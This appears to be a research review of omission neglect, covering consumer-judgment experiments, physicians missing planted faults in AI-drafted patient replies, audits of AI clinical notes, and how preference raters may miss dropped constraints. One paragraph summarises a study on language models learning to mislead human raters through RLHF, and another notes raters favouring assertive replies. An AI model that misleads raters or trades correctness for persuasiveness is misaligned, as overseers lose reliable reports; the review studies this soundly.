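*Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026) uses the term *omission neglect* for people's tendency not to notice what is missing from a product description. It adds that people who do notice a gap often fill it with a guess, which makes them more confident. A host who notices that an AI-generated recipe doesn't mention allergies might assume that the model has accounted for them.

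Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, tested one possible cause, that people judge what matters by what a description mentions. They had 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and the others about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the comments away and asked the students to list the four to eight features that matter most in any bicycle.

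On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that only the other group had read about. Each set of features was the missing one in half the design, so a difference in importance between the sets can't alone explain the gap. The gap was largest among students who knew little about bicycles (2.31 against 1.00). Those who knew a lot showed no reliable gap, but there were only 18 of them.

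The students may just have written down what was fresh in their minds, or assumed that anyone describing a bicycle would mention the important things. The researchers doubt that the second explanation is enough, because it should apply to knowledgeable students too. Their argument is weak because there were only 18 knowledgeable students.

In another experiment, 83 students read about a car with three good features. Half of them also read about a second car, described by six other features. On a scale from −4 to +4, students who saw only the first car rated it 1.29 on average, while those who saw both rated it 0.66. Students who saw only the first car also treated its features as more important than the other six, but those who saw both did not. Reading about the second car had apparently reminded them of what the first description left out.

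This may matter for preference data, because raters usually compare two replies. If one recipe uses yoghurt and explains that it is egg-free, the contrast could help a rater notice the eggs in the other. If both recipes contain eggs, the rater has no such reminder.

### A complete list of features

A third experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues comes closest to testing a checklist. Ninety-eight business students read about three good features of a car, then divided 100% of the importance among the items on a list. One group's list had only those three features and a line for "all other attributes", while the other group's had nine features and the same line.

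| | Three features listed | Nine features listed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance given to the three described features | 80.8% | 34.7% |
| Rating of the car (−4 to +4) | 1.65 | 0.31 |

With the short list, students left only 19.2% for everything else that might matter in a car. With the long list, the same unmentioned features and the extra line received 65.3%. (The paper prints the two ratings in the opposite order, but its wording and its conclusion both require the order shown here.)

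The form itself could have produced most of the difference between the percentages. A student who divided the points equally among the lines on the form would give the three features 75% with the short list and 30% with the long one, which is close to the actual results. The ratings are better evidence, because equal division doesn't explain why students who had worked through the long list liked the car less.

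A complete list may therefore help people consider what a description leaves out. But someone has to write the list, as with AI judges, and in this experiment the researchers wrote it. The experiment also had students judge a car with unknown features, which differs from checking whether a reply meets a stated condition.

### Planted faults in messages to patients

A better test for AI text is to plant faults in it and count how many people fix them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians. Each physician received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

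On average, the 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of them failed to deal adequately with each fault, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Based on this, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the study of AI judges and clinical notes, suggests that AI judges, unlike human reviewers, are worse at catching omissions than factual errors. The study included no human test of its own and describes the comparison as indicative only.

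The four faulty drafts covered two kinds of fault, so each kind had at most three examples, and the result depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted. One glaring omission or one subtle factual error could hide a real difference. Even if there were two drafts of each kind, there would be only 40 decisions per kind, and chance could easily hide a true gap of 10 or 15 percentage points.

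The study also measured only whether physicians corrected the drafts. A physician may have noticed an omission but judged the reply good enough to send. Whether the physician noticed matters less to the patient, who gets the same message either way.

### Counting omissions in clinical notes

Audits of AI-written clinical notes can seem to contradict this result, because most of the errors that human auditors find are omissions. Omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors in three such audits, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The highest figure comes from *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024).

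In one study, researchers staged 14 consultations with actors trained to play patients and had GPT-4 write three notes from each transcript. Clinical experts listed the facts each note should contain, and two raters marked every fact as correct, wrong or missing. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, of which 86.3% were omissions, 10.5% were additions and 3.2% were incorrect facts. One note for a patient with pneumonia left out the recommendation to admit them to hospital.

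Notes from the same transcript often left out different things. Only 53% of the facts were correct in all three notes, and nearly 30% were correct in just one or two. So a doctor can't learn which facts the model tends to drop and check only those.

These figures measure how often omissions occur, not how easily people notice them. The raters found so many omissions because they used a checklist to look for each fact in turn. The share also depends on the checklist's length, since a longer one gives raters more chances to record an omission, even of details that a good doctor might leave out on purpose.

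*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a Californian health system in which 31 physicians reviewed 356 AI notes from their own consultations, usually on the same day. They had no checklist, but answered a short survey with separate questions about omitted, invented and wrongly included information.

The physicians reported that 18% of the notes had omissions, 11.5% had invented content and 9.3% had information that was wrongly included. They rated seven omissions and nine inventions as serious risks to the patient. So people who know what happened and are asked directly can report omissions more often than other faults.

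Omissions made up about 45% of the faults in this pilot, compared with 86.3% in the audit by Kernberg and colleagues. The physicians had no transcript, so they may have forgotten some details. But the difference could also arise because the pilot used a different AI system, counted each type of fault at most once per note, and defined an omission as something the physician would have included. The two figures therefore can't show how many omissions the physicians missed.

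### With and without the source

An auditor can compare each part of a note with the transcript, but someone rating chatbot replies often sees only the reply and a short prompt. The rater can check a cake recipe for eggs if the prompt says that a guest can't eat them. But if the host mentioned this thirty messages earlier and the rater sees only the last message, a vanilla sponge made with eggs looks like a good answer.

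Software can help readers check a statement by linking it to its source. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) points out that a fact left out of a summary of a patient's record has no such link. To be sure nothing is missing, a reader has to read the whole record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even readers who have the source miss many omissions. In *CARE* (2026), a study of a system that flags possible faults in medical summaries, three clinicians read AI summaries beside the original documents and highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects this result and other published figures:

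| Task | Source beside the reader | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians editing AI replies to patients | No | about 25–33% |
| Clinicians checking AI summaries | Yes | 50.4% |
| Radiologists looking for missing words | Not needed, because the text gives the gap away | 42–92%, average 61.8% |

The pattern fits the idea that people find omissions more easily when they can compare the text with a source. But the omissions, readers and instructions all differed, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from having the source.

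*CARE* also randomly assigned some documents to a version with flags on possible omissions and inventions. The system flagged 56.7% of the omissions and the clinicians found another 22.3%, for a total of about 79%. This total includes flagged omissions even if the clinician ignored the flag, so some of the gain is automatic. However, all three clinicians also highlighted more true omissions themselves when they had the flags.

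It was also hard to decide what counted as an omission. By the study's own labels, only 17.7% of the flags were correct, and the clinicians' highlights were no more precise. The clinicians independently highlighted about half of the flagged sentences, so they often thought a sentence was important when it wasn't labeled that way. A low detection rate can therefore partly reflect disagreement about what the summary needed to include. The egg rule leaves less room for such disagreement.

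### What preference raters reward

Raters who choose between two replies don't have to report what is wrong with either. If a user asks for a recipe without eggs and a rater prefers the reply that includes them, the rater may have overlooked the eggs, or noticed them and liked the recipe anyway. Both cases look the same in the preference data.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) examined which faults affect people's overall scores. The scores reflected many kinds of error but underrepresented factual mistakes and inconsistency. The study also varied how assertive the replies sounded. Raters preferred the more assertive replies, and assertiveness distorted their judgments of errors. A recipe confidently described as perfect for the party might benefit in the same way. Because factual mistakes and inconsistencies are visible in the text, their underrepresentation in the scores suggests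 that raters undervalue several kinds of fault, not only missing content.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) includes an experiment that rewarded one model for answering questions correctly and another for writing programs that passed every test. The models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The question-answering model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and its unconvincing explanations often led people to say they were unsure.

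This result shows that approval can depend on how convincing a reply is as well as on whether it is right. The raters weren't necessarily careless, since it is reasonable to be unsure when an explanation is poor. The experiment tested wrong answers and faulty programs but did not test dropped constraints.

A checklist might help raters, as the long list of car features helped the students. Qin and colleagues found that experts agreed more often on questions about single constraints than on an overall mark, but agreement doesn't prove that they caught more omissions. No published experiment appears to have given a list of constraints to some preference raters but not others, then compared how often each group chose the reply that dropped a constraint.

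### Selective blindness or general inattention

People clearly miss many omissions, but the evidence that they miss them more than other faults is weak. The studies of bicycles and cars show that people neglect missing information when they have no firm criteria of their own, but don't compare this with how often people overlook an equally important false statement. The one planted-fault study that makes this comparison found similar rates for both, but it used only four faulty drafts. People also overlook false details, as when they answer the question about Moses and the ark without noticing that it should say Noah.

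*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that doctors may trust AI notes too much and so be less likely to notice omissions than visible errors. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

Most of the errors that reach the user can be omissions even if readers catch omissions at the same rate as other errors. The notes in the audit by Kernberg and colleagues had about 20.4 omissions and 3.2 other errors per case. If a reader caught 30% of each, about 14 omissions and two other errors would remain. Someone who later examined the approved notes might wrongly conclude that the reader was worse at noticing omissions than other errors.

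A fairer test would compare a complete reply with two flawed copies. For the cake, one copy could leave out the baking powder and the other could give an oven temperature that burns the cake, so that either fault ruins it. Each reader would see only one version, and some would also get a list of what the recipe needs. The complete version would show how often readers report faults that aren't there, since someone who complains about every recipe would otherwise seem good at spotting faults. Asking readers to name any fault as well as rate the recipe would show whether they had missed it or had noticed it and didn't mind.
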